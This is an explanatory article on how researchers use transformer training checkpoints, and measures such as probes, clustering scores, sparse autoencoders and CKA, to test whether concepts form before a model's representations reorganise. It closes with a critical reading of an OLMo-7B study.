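# Whether concepts form before a transformer reorganises its representations: evidence from training checkpoints

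## Transformers, checkpoints and the measures used to follow a concept

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. Some developers publish copies of the weights saved during training, called checkpoints. Researchers can use these to study when a model began to represent a category such as *bird* or *plural*, and whether the way it represents that category kept changing afterwards. Some researchers report that models form the category first and reorganise its representation later.

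This kind of history can change how we interpret a finished model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a model is a snapshot of a process. One of their examples is the neuron that responds to a single class of input. Such neurons seemed a promising way to understand a network until later work found that they hurt its performance and were left over from early training.

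### Inside a transformer

Almost every model in this literature is a transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of research models whose vectors range from 512 entries in the smallest model (70 million weights) to 5,120 in the largest (12 billion weights).

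The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 6 in the smallest of these models and 36 in the largest. Inside a layer, attention carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward network processes each position by itself. Neither overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feedforward}_\ell$$

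So the vector at any position is the sum of the initial lookup and whatever the layers have added so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The weights are the same for every text. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular text, and studies of concepts mostly look at these. For example, a researcher can read the residual stream at "robin" in "The robin sat on the fence" after layer 3 or layer 10, and compare it with the residual stream at the same layer and position when "sparrow" replaces "robin".

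### Training, loss and checkpoints

A language model is trained by repeatedly predicting the next token in a text. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the example "I like my coffee with cream and ___". The network gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If that token is "sugar", the loss is 0.69 when the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when the probability was 0.01. In each training step, the optimizer (the algorithm that changes the weights) averages the loss over a batch of text and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A Pythia step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or just over two million tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion.

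Training doesn't explicitly teach the model about birds. If "robin" and "sparrow" end up with similar vectors, it is presumably because similar words tend to surround them, and treating them alike lowers the loss. The loss curve doesn't show when the vectors became similar because, as Trott points out, it averages over many things that a model may learn at different times. Dating a concept requires looking inside the model at many points in training.

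A checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one step, makes that possible. Some releases also include the optimizer's state, the running statistics about past updates that training needs to continue smoothly. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), a study of how models learn about categories and their members, relied on this state to resume training a small Pythia model from step 50,000 on its original data stream, with a synthetic taxonomy mixed in.

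A checkpoint stores a model's weights, but not its activations or training data. Researchers produce the activations by running the same sentences through the weights at every checkpoint, so any difference in activations comes from the weights. For its models, the Pythia team published a tool that reconstructs each batch of data used in training.

### Five measurements of one concept

Suppose a researcher has recorded the residual stream at one layer of one checkpoint, for each noun in a few hundred sentences about birds, fish, tools and furniture. There are several ways to check whether the model represents robin and sparrow as birds, and they can give different results.

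A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of a vector's entries and returns "bird" if the sum passes a threshold. The researcher fits the probe's weights on some nouns and tests it on others. If a probe fitted without "robin" or "sparrow" classifies both as birds, and does well on the other test words, the concept is decodable at that layer. This shows that the information is present, but Kendiukhov (2025) warns in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that the model may not be using it.

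A clustering score starts without the categories. An algorithm sorts the vectors into groups by distance alone, and the researcher then compares the groups with the human categories. Mutual information, $I$, is the amount that a word's group reveals about its category. Even random groups reveal a little by luck, so adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the expected lucky amount and rescales. With $U$ for the groups, $V$ for the categories and $H$ for entropy, one common form is

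$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(U,V) - \mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(U)+H(V)\right) - \mathbb{E}[I]}$$

An AMI of 1 means the two groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no better than chance. The score rises when robin and sparrow are grouped with other birds, and falls when robin is grouped with hammer. Clusters follow the bigger differences between activations, such as how common a word is, but a probe can pick out a fainter bird direction. A probe may therefore find *bird* in activations whose AMI is still low.

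A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network. Researchers train it to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad \text{most } f_i(x) = 0$$

Each entry in the list is a feature, with a strength $f_i$ that varies from word to word and a fixed decoder direction $d_i$ (the constant $b$ is the same for every word). The SAE learns these features without being given any categories. A feature that is active on robin, sparrow and owl but not on trout or hammer is a candidate bird feature, and the researcher can look for it at other checkpoints. Matching features between checkpoints is difficult because two SAEs with different random starts can learn different lists. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on several checkpoints at once to avoid this problem.

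Effective rank concerns the whole cloud of activations, with no reference to birds. It is an estimate of how many dimensions the cloud really occupies, which can be far fewer than the 512 or 5,120 available. The version called RankMe stacks the vectors into a matrix, takes its singular values $\sigma_i$ (roughly, how far the cloud extends in each independent direction), turns them into shares that sum to one, and computes

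$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Two equal singular values give a score of 2, and a 90 to 10 split gives about 1.4. If the vectors for robin, sparrow, trout and hammer all point in nearly the same direction, the score is close to 1 and little variation is left to distinguish birds from fish. A higher score means the variation is spread over more directions, but those directions may reflect grammar or word frequency just as well as differences between animals.

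Ablation tests whether a model uses a particular component, such as an attention head or the part of the residual stream along the probe's bird direction, by deleting it and running the model again. If the probability of "bird" after "A robin is a kind of" falls sharply, and deleting a random direction does no such damage, the model was relying on the deleted component. Trott describes an experiment of this type on words like "lamb", which means one thing after "marinated" and another after "friendly". At each checkpoint, he and a co-author removed the attention heads that attended from the ambiguous word to the cue. This made the model worse at separating the senses, except early in training, when it could not yet separate them. The damage was smaller in larger models, where other heads did similar work, so an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the model was not using the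 deleted component.

In course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group, probe accuracy is used to show when a concept becomes linearly accessible, and ablation to show when a component becomes necessary. There is no reason to expect these to happen at the same time, so a statement such as "the model learned *bird* at step 5,000" is incomplete if it leaves out which test was used.

### Who publishes checkpoints

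Most developers release only a model's final weights, or nothing. Pythia was an early exception. It includes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same data in the same order, with 154 checkpoints each. The checkpoints were saved at step 0, at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps to the end of training. In a 2023 comparison by Biderman and colleagues, the next-highest number of checkpoints was 30.

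Even Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, which is a problem because Trott found that the models he tested began to tell word senses apart at around step 1,000. Other suites have worse coverage early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which tracks changes in the final matrix, needed good coverage around step 1,000 and rejected several suites before settling on Pythia and OLMo-2. OLMo-2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory whose OLMo models are the other main suite used in this research. Ai2 also published a separate early-training release for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses it.

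More training checkpoints have become available since. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released every intermediate checkpoint of two models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, extends the practice to a model with 375 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) presents five small models as a successor to Pythia, whose largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge.

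| Suite | Sizes | Published checkpoints | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M–12B | 154 per model; dense before step 512, then every 1,000 steps | Biderman and colleagues |
| OLMo-2, early-training release | 1B | 37, every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000 | *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | all intermediate ones, but none between steps 0 and 1,000 in the first stage | Ettinger and colleagues; *Learning to Read Out* |
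| SmolLM3 | 3B | every 40,000 steps, about 94 billion tokens apart | *Learning to Read Out* |
| K2-Horizon | 0.9B–375B | 380 over six models, later training stages included | *K2-Horizon* |
| Olmicro | 275M–2.7B | 1,707 over five models, mostly every 1,000 steps | Ai2 |

In Olmicro, 80% of the layers are recurrent. They carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using ordinary attention, so a result there may not transfer to a standard transformer. The number of tokens per training step also differs between families, so it is safer to compare their timing in tokens than in steps. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model took about 1.4 million steps over 5.9 trillion tokens, or roughly four million tokens a step, twice as many as Pythia.

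Even when checkpoints are available, researchers still have to download and run them. The final weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes. If its 68 checkpoints are all that big, they total about 50 terabytes. Researchers skip checkpoints even with smaller models. The experiments in *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) covered all 154 checkpoints of a 14-million-weight Pythia model, but only 20 for each of the larger ones. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 Pythia steps, with none between 3,000 and 13,000, so it could not distinguish a change at step 4,000 from one at step 12,000.

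Models can also be too small to study. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) left out Pythia models under 410 million weights because they performed too poorly. Much of the evidence therefore comes from open models of a few hundred million to about ten billion weights, which are large enough to have the ability in question but small enough to run a hundred times. Commercial systems are far larger, and their developers do not publish training checkpoints.

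The checkpoint files themselves need checking. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) compared the contents of Pythia checkpoints and found that the 2.8-billion-parameter model's files for steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 load identical weights. A measurement plotted across those three steps would be perfectly flat, which could be mistaken for evidence that the representation had settled early.

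### Acquisition first, reorganisation later?

The question is whether a model first acquires a concept, by one stated test, and later reorganises its representation of that concept, by another. To use invented numbers, a probe for *bird* might already classify robins and sparrows correctly at step 2,000, while the layer where it does so most easily keeps changing until step 50,000. The phrase "concept formation followed by architectural reorganisation" comes from a study of OLMo-7B, where "architectural" refers to a shift of semantic processing between layers while the network's design stays fixed.

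Some papers use "concept formation" in a different sense, for how a word's representation changes from layer to layer in a single trained model. After layer 2, the vector for "robin" may look much like that of any other noun, and by layer 10 it may be close to the vectors for other birds. These changes happen every time the model processes the word, and the weights stay fixed. They therefore don't show whether training produced the bird category before or after determining which layer would hold it.

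## What it would mean for a concept to form before its geometry sharpens

A researcher who claims that a concept formed before its geometry sharpened has to establish when each event happened in training. The date of formation depends on the test for the concept. The date of sharpening depends on what "geometry" means, which could be almost any property of how the activation vectors are arranged.

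### When has a concept formed?

The most common test is decodability, which counts a concept as formed once a linear probe can predict it from the activations with some stated accuracy. But a probe can do well by memorising that "robin" goes with "bird". *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by training a second probe on labels assigned to words at random and subtracting its score from the first probe's. The difference is called the probe's selectivity.

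Under another test, a sparse autoencoder feature has formed once the set of tokens it is active on stops changing. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, correlate a feature's activations at earlier checkpoints with its activations at the end of training, on the same 20,000 token positions. This test doesn't use human categories. Some of the stable features they found respond to the placeholder for an unreadable character, so a stable feature isn't necessarily a concept in the everyday sense.

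The strictest test is causal and requires that deleting the concept's direction makes the model's output worse. An easier substitute is to test behaviour, for example by checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to "the keys are" than to "the keys is", although this doesn't reveal which part of the activations the output depends on.

Whether a concept forms before a geometric change can depend on the test used to date the concept. For subject–verb agreement in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, Wang and colleagues found that probe selectivity rose most steeply at about step 297, while accuracy on a grammar benchmark rose most steeply at about step 1,414. If the geometry changed at step 700, the concept would have formed before the change by the probe test but after it by the behavioural test.

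### Which geometry?

"Geometry" has at least five meanings in this literature.

- Separation and tightness: how far the centre of the birds is from the centre of the fish, compared with the scatter within each group.
- Direction: whether the vector that points from fish to birds, or the decoder direction of a bird feature, has stopped turning.
- Dimensionality: the effective rank of the whole cloud of activations, for example its RankMe score.
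- Best layer: where in the stack a probe or clustering score finds the concept most easily.
- Loss sensitivity: how much the prediction loss would change if the activation moved slightly along the bird direction. Concept Energy, the measure that Wang and colleagues propose, is of this type.

Different properties of a concept's geometry can change separately. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, fit a cone to the activations of each concept and record its axis, its angular width and the range of vector lengths inside it. They followed the concept *minute* in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model during reinforcement learning on maths problems. At layer 27 the cone's width fell from 0.711 to 0.594 (in cosine distance) while its axis stayed fairly stable. In a model that answers questions about images, the vector lengths in the final layer settled within about 50 steps while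 the axes kept turning, so whether the geometry had settled by then depends on which of the two properties is meant.

Whether a researcher finds sharpening can also depend on which layer they measure. When Tang and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, the cones narrowed from about 0.61 to 0.28 in the final block, which counts as sharpening, but widened in the earlier blocks. I would not put much weight on the exact widths, because each cone's width depends only on its most distant example, so one odd image could change it.

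Three tests of formation and five senses of geometry give fifteen possible claims. The table spells out five of them.

| "Formed" means | "Geometry" means | The claim | A result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe reads *bird* | Separation | Birds and fish keep moving apart after a probe can tell them apart | Separation stops growing once the probe succeeds |
| A feature fires on its final set of tokens | Direction | Its decoder direction keeps turning after the set has settled | Direction settles first, or at the same checkpoint |
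| Deleting the bird direction harms predictions | Best layer | The model uses *bird* before the concept reaches its final layer | The best layer is fixed before deletion has any effect |
| A probe reads *bird* | Dimensionality | The whole space expands or contracts after *bird* is decodable | The space changes first |
| A probe reads *bird* | Loss sensitivity | The loss comes to depend on the bird direction only after a probe can find it | Sensitivity peaks before decodability rises |

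### Earlier, necessary or causal

This section uses A for the formation of the concept and B for the geometric change, each with a named measurement. The claim that A precedes B can then have three strengths.

The weakest claim is that A happens earlier. Testing it requires a rule for dating each event from its curve. Wang and colleagues find the interval between checkpoints with the steepest rise per unit of log training step, and place the event at that interval's midpoint on the log scale. They treat two events as tied if they are less than half a checkpoint interval apart. A tie is evidence against the claim that A came first, or at best no evidence for it, and the reverse order contradicts it.

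A result should also hold when the timing is measured differently. Wang and colleagues tested the reverse hypothesis, that a geometric signal in the loss appears before a concept can be decoded. In the 410-million-parameter model, the signal came first for 11 of 12 concepts when they dated it by its first clear peak, but for only 4 when they dated it by the point where half of its total had accumulated.

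A stronger claim is that the geometry never sharpens unless the concept has formed. One model in which the geometry sharpens while the concept fails its test would refute this, however many others show the expected order, but simultaneous change would not. Some claims of this kind are true by arithmetic. If birds and fish are far apart compared with their scatter, a linear probe can separate them, so well-separated classes are always decodable. Similarly, before the activations contain any information about birds, a probe's direction is mostly noise and changes with each fit. A stable direction will therefore nearly always appear after decodability, and finding that order is not much of a discovery.

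The strongest claim is that forming a concept causes its geometry to sharpen. Checkpoints from one ordinary run can't establish this, because something else, such as a falling learning rate, might drive both. Stecher and colleagues describe their evidence, including their finding that "function precedes direction", as correlational. A causal test would delay the concept and check whether the geometry sharpens late too. For example, one could keep most sentences about birds out of the training data until step 50,000. If the geometry of *bird* still changed on its usual schedule, that would be evidence against the causal claim. If it changed late, the result would be ambiguous, because the geometry might depend directly on the missing sentences. The ideal intervention would affect the geometry only through the concept, and I'm not sure how one would build it for most concepts.

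### One process that looks like two stages

Even the weakest claim is easy to support by accident. Suppose the activations for birds and fish form two round clouds of equal size, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $s$ in every direction and centres a distance $D$ apart. The best classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, $D/2$ from each centre. It makes a mistake when noise carries a word more than $D/2$ towards the other cloud, so its accuracy is

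$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{D}{2s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations.

Suppose $D/s$ grows linearly from 0 to 10 over 100 training steps. At step $t$, $D/s$ is $t/10$ and the accuracy is $\Phi(t/20)$.

| Step | Separation $D/s$ | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 13.5 | 1.35 | 75% |
| 20 | 2 | 84% |
| 33 | 3.3 | 95% |
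| 50 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 100 | 10 | over 99.9999% |

The only change during training is that the clouds move apart at a constant rate. Accuracy is halfway from chance to perfect at about step 13.5, while separation is halfway to its final value at step 50. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, it flattens while separation keeps growing, which on a graph looks like a concept that forms early and a geometry that sharpens for a long time afterwards.

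The classes kept separating after a probe could already distinguish them, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that learning happened in two stages.

The size of the gap also depends partly on how we choose to measure it. Many separation scores use squared distances, and $D^2/s^2$ reaches half its final value at step 71. Under the steepest-rise rule on a log scale, accuracy changes at step 20 and separation at the end of the run. If the same 100 steps took $D/s$ only from 0 to 2, accuracy would be halfway to its final 84% at step 44, and the gap would almost vanish. So a concept with a longer delay than another may just be easier, with accuracy that neared its maximum sooner.

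To claim that a concept forms before its geometry sharpens, we have to rule out a single process behind both measurements. One way is to convert accuracy into the separation it implies, $D/s = 2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, and compare that with the measured separation. An accuracy of 84% implies a separation of about 2. If the measured separation at that checkpoint is also 2, and the two keep agreeing, there is only one process to explain. The comparison stops working near 100% accuracy. Accuracies of 99.9% and 99.99% imply separations of 6.2 and 7.4, but on a test set of 1,000 words they differ by about one mistake. Real activations also don't form round clouds, so I would simulate a single steady process with the same checkpoints, probe and sample size, and check whether the observed gap is longer than the simulated one.

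The other way is to find a change that growing separation would not produce, such as the bird direction turning relative to other concepts or the best layer moving. Either would be a sign of reorganisation.

Clustering scores need extra care because they can rise late for reasons unrelated to the concept. Suppose birds and fish are 4 units apart with noise of 1, so the best probe is right 98% of the time, but the activations also vary along an unrelated direction, word frequency, with a standard deviation of 10. The clusters will then follow word frequency, and their AMI with the animal categories will be near 0. If training later shrinks the frequency direction to a standard deviation of 0.5, the clusters will match the animal categories and the AMI will jump. This time *bird* really was decodable before it formed clusters, but the separation between birds and fish did not change between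 the two dates.

### A rotation that changes no distance

Tracking a concept's direction can also mislead, because the direction can change between checkpoints while the distances between representations stay the same. Suppose the whole activation space rotates by 60 degrees in a plane that contains the bird direction. The cosine between the old and new bird directions is $\cos 60° = 0.5$, which looks like a large change. But robin is exactly as far from sparrow and from trout as before, and a probe rotated with the space makes the same predictions.

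Under the same rotation, a direction at right angles to the plane keeps a cosine of 1, while the cosine for a direction at 45 degrees to the plane falls to 0.75. So *bird* could look unstable and *tool* could look settled although their positions relative to each other have not changed. In a space of 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so 0.5 is still a strong resemblance.

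Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that a layer's output stays the same if the activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the weights that read them by its inverse. They argue that a comparison of two networks should therefore be unaffected by rotation, which preserves all distances. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, note an exception: if individual coordinates have a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", rotating them does change something. Two checkpoints of one run fall somewhere in between. They share a coordinate system, so such a rotation is a real change in the weights, but it doesn't change how the model arranges its concepts.

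### Comparing representations between checkpoints

Researchers have several ways to compare two checkpoints, and they treat this rotation differently.

Principal angles compare two subspaces, such as the directions a probe uses at two checkpoints. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among vectors perpendicular to those already used. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $U^\top V$. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues cite, used principal angles to track probe subspaces across checkpoints. Principal angles are unaffected by rotation within a subspace, so if *bird* occupied the whole plane that rotated, both angles would be 0. They still measure a rotation that moves the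 subspace, so for a single *bird* direction the angle is still 60 degrees.

Procrustes alignment deals with the rotation first. Let $R$ and $R'$ hold the activations of the same words at two checkpoints, one word per row. The method finds the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings them closest:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert RQ - R' \rVert_F$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example, $Q$ is the 60-degree rotation and the remaining distance is 0. A researcher can then apply $Q$ to the old bird direction and take its cosine with the new one, which is 1. Klabunde and colleagues call the version for individual vectors aligned cosine similarity, and researchers have used it to follow word meanings over time.

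Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two checkpoints without using directions. For each checkpoint, one makes a table of the similarity between every pair of words. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a 2025 survey, describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables after centring.

 For centred activations $X$ and $Y$, the linear version is

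$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* notes that neither rotation nor uniform scaling changes it. In the rotation example it is exactly 1.

That is the right answer for the whole space, but it can hide a change in a single concept. Suppose word frequency accounts for 100 times as much variance as the difference between birds and fish. This time only the bird direction changes, turning 60 degrees towards the frequency direction.

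| Measure | Whole space rotates by 60° | Only the bird direction turns by 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Principal angle | 60° | 60° |
| Cosine after Procrustes alignment | 1 | about 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.99 |

Only the aligned cosine clearly separates the two cases. The raw cosine and the principal angle are the same in both, and CKA hardly changes in either. Stecher and colleagues compare decoder directions by raw cosine, and Tang and colleagues compare the axes of their cones the same way, so some of the drift in both studies could be rotation of the whole space.

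CKA is just as insensitive in real networks. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took the last layer of BERT, an earlier transformer, and deleted its principal components (the independent directions of variation), starting with the smallest. They tested how many they had to delete before each measure showed a bigger difference than it did between two networks trained from different random starts. CKA required deleting 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a probe for whether a sentence was positive or negative had dropped from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. Procrustes distance required deleting about 85%, at which point the probe's accuracy was 70%.

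CKA can also fall when the concept hasn't changed. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that linear CKA is sensitive to unequal scaling of features and to redundant features. If two independent directions have equal variance, multiplying the variance of one by ten lowers CKA to 0.77, even if the other, unchanged direction is the one for birds.

Procrustes alignment is the better choice for following one concept, provided the researcher fits $Q$ on a broad sample of text that leaves out the concept's own words. Otherwise the alignment may remove part of the movement the researcher wants to measure. The researcher also needs to centre and scale the activations first, as Ding and colleagues do, because Procrustes distance would otherwise count uniform growth in vector length as a change of geometry.

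## The OLMo-7B study that reported concept formation before reorganisation

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2026), a poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR, mostly compares how people and more than 40 finished models group nouns into categories. It also follows a single model, OLMo-7B, through training. Shani and colleagues report that OLMo-7B's grouping came to resemble the human one mostly within the first 100,000 training steps, and that the layer where the resemblance was strongest moved over the next 400,000. They call the first change concept formation and the second architectural reorganisation.

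### The human categories

The human data come from three experiments in the 1970s, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. They cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. The data also include ratings of how typical each item is of its category (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin), but the comparison with OLMo-7B's groups needs only the category labels.

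Most of the items are concrete nouns with few meanings. The median item has two senses in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, although "saw" has 28 and "running" has 52. The model has to represent all of a word's senses with the one vector it produces for that word, so a few items are bound to have vectors in unexpected positions.

### From a sentence to a layer number

The procedure for finished models, which the training analysis applies at each checkpoint, goes like this:

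1. Put each item into the same short sentence, "This is a robin.", and run it through the model.
2. At every layer, take the vectors at the item's own tokens and average them. The tokenizers in the paper split an item into about two tokens on average, so most items need this step.
3. Sort the averaged vectors into groups with k-means. This algorithm starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the groups settle. K is the number of human categories.
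4. Compute the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between these groups and the human categories.
5. Keep the highest AMI found at any layer, and note which layer it was.

At each checkpoint, the highest AMI is the evidence for concept formation, and the layer where it occurs is the evidence for reorganisation.

OLMo-7B processes text from left to right, so the vector at "robin" can depend only on "This is a" and on the word itself. Those three words are the same for every item and don't indicate whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. The procedure therefore comes close to measuring how the model represents nouns in isolation.

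### The reported trajectory

Shani and colleagues applied this to 57 checkpoints, taken about every 10,000 steps from step 1,000 (about 4 billion tokens) to step 557,000 (about 2.5 trillion tokens).

| | Steps 1,000 to 100,000 | Steps 100,000 to 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest AMI | from near 0 to about 0.45 | keeps rising slowly |
| Layer with the highest AMI | no figures in the main text | from 29 to 23 |
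| The authors' name for the phase | concept formation | architectural reorganisation |

The paper describes 0.45 as 80% of the final agreement, which would put the final AMI at about 0.56. A fifth of the total rise therefore happens in the second phase. OLMo-7B has 32 layers, so the best layer moved from about 91% of the way through the network to about 72%. The paper calls this a move from deep to mid-network layers, although layer 23 is well past the middle.

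The study interprets the move as a gain in efficiency, in which the model relies early on deep representations that depend heavily on memorisation and later develops a more distributed encoding nearer the middle. It suggests that some abilities may seem to appear suddenly in language models because the model is reorganising knowledge it already had. The cautious wording ("hints", "may explain") is justified because AMI doesn't measure memorisation. AMI also shows where the groups best match human categories, but the model may do the categorising elsewhere. Showing where it does so would take an ablation at layers 23 and 29.

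### What "efficient" means here

The authors have a formula for efficiency. It scores any division of a set of items $X$ into clusters $C$:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c} |C_c|\,\sigma_c^2$$

$$I(X;C) = \log_2|X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_c |C_c| \log_2 |C_c|$$

Here $|X|$ is the number of items, $|C_c|$ is the number in cluster $c$, and $\sigma_c^2$ is the average squared distance of that cluster's vectors from their centre. The first term is the number of bits needed to distinguish the clusters. The second, called distortion, is the detail lost by replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster. The weight $\beta$ is 1 in the main analysis, and a lower $\mathcal{L}$ counts as more efficient.

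The two terms trade off against each other. If each of the 1,049 items has its own cluster, the distortion is 0, but specifying an item's cluster takes $\log_2 1049$, or about 10, bits. If all the items share one cluster, specifying it takes 0 bits and the distortion is the variance of the whole set.

Between these extremes, the first term depends on how evenly the items are divided among the clusters. If 1,024 items are split evenly into 32 clusters, the term is 5 bits. If 993 of them are in one cluster and the other 31 each have their own, it is about 0.35 bits. A model could therefore lower this term by putting most nouns in one cluster, as long as the distortion didn't rise by more than the term fell.

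When the clusters come from k-means, nothing in $\mathcal{L}$ refers to human categories, so a falling $\mathcal{L}$ during training doesn't show that the model's concepts are getting better or more human. $\mathcal{L}$ also adds bits to squared distances, which depend on the length of the vectors. Unless the vectors are first rescaled to a standard length, halving every vector divides the second term, the distortion, by four without changing the clusters.

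Shani and colleagues find that the models' clusters have a lower $\mathcal{L}$ than human categories do, and conclude that models favour statistical compression while people keep richer distinctions. Some of that difference may come from the method. Human categories have no vectors of their own, so their distortion presumably has to be computed on a model's vectors. K-means searches for the grouping with the least distortion on those same vectors, so at the same K the human categories are unlikely to have a lower distortion term.

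Whether human categories look inefficient also depends on what the compression is meant to preserve. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky had language models develop colour-naming systems over simulated generations. They scored the systems with the information bottleneck, which measures how much relevant information a code keeps for the number of bits it uses. Human colour naming is near-optimal by that standard, and of the models they tested, only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of near-optimal trade-offs found in people. This doesn't refute the result about nouns, since both the domain and the score are different. But it suggests that the apparent inefficiency of human categories comes more from the choice of $\mathcal{L}$ than from the categories themselves.

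The evidence that efficiency leads to ability is weaker still. Across 13 finished, instruction-tuned models, $\mathcal{L}$ had no significant correlation with scores on the MMLU knowledge test ($r = -0.20$, $p = 0.51$). The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had the worst $\mathcal{L}$ of the 13 and the best MMLU score. Thirteen models is a small sample, but if efficiency in this sense produced new abilities, we might expect to see some sign of it.

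### Is there a boundary at 100,000 steps?

The plots that show the two phases most clearly use only six of the 57 checkpoints. The authors call these six representative: steps 1,000, 101,000, 201,000, 301,000, 401,000 and 501,000. The reported boundary between the phases falls on the second, step 101,000. Any curve that rises quickly and levels off will seem to bend at the second point if nearly all of the rise happens before it.

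Suppose AMI starts at 0 and approaches 0.56, with the remaining gap halving every 43,000 steps. This invented curve describes a single process with no phases.

| Step | 1,000 | 101,000 | 201,000 | 301,000 | 401,000 | 501,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Joining these points with straight lines gives a steep climb to 0.45 and then a gentle slope. A second invented curve could jump to 0.45 by step 20,000, stay there until step 101,000 and then rise slowly. It would give nearly the same six points, although its first phase would end more than five times sooner.

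The full set of 57 checkpoints is better than the six-point version because it includes eleven up to step 101,000. The study reports that measurements fluctuate considerably from one checkpoint to the next, but the overall trend matches the six-point version. This supports an early rise followed by a slow one, but doesn't identify step 100,000 as the point where one kind of learning gave way to another.

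The paper also describes the boundary imprecisely. It reports that AMI reached 80% of its final value within the first 10% of training, but step 100,000 is 18% of the way to step 557,000, and 10% would be about step 56,000.

100,000 steps of this run is more than 400 billion tokens, which is very long by the standards of other checkpoint studies and longer than a Pythia model's whole training run. The first OLMo-7B checkpoint in the study, at 4 billion tokens, is already later than some of the changes that researchers have dated in Pythia. For example, Wang and colleagues found that subject–verb agreement became more decodable after only about 0.6 billion tokens. That is a different concept in a much smaller model, so the dates may not carry over, but a probe may still have been able to tell birds from furniture in OLMo-7B while AMI was close to zero.

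### The geometry changes in the first phase too

AMI is a measure of geometry, since it depends on which differences between the vectors are large enough to determine the clusters. Under another definition, the study's "concept formation" could therefore be the sharpening of concepts that had formed earlier. The study reports the order in which two geometric measurements changed, the quality of the best clusters and the layer that contains them. A probe fitted at the same checkpoints would have shown when the concepts could first be decoded.

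The paper's other measurements don't supply it. Shani and colleagues also tracked $\mathcal{L}$, the effective rank of the activations, and the sparsity of the model's attention. They measured sparsity with the Gini coefficient and a related measure by Hoyer, which are both low when values are spread evenly and approach 1 when a few dominate. All of these changed quickly early in training and slowly afterwards, as AMI did.

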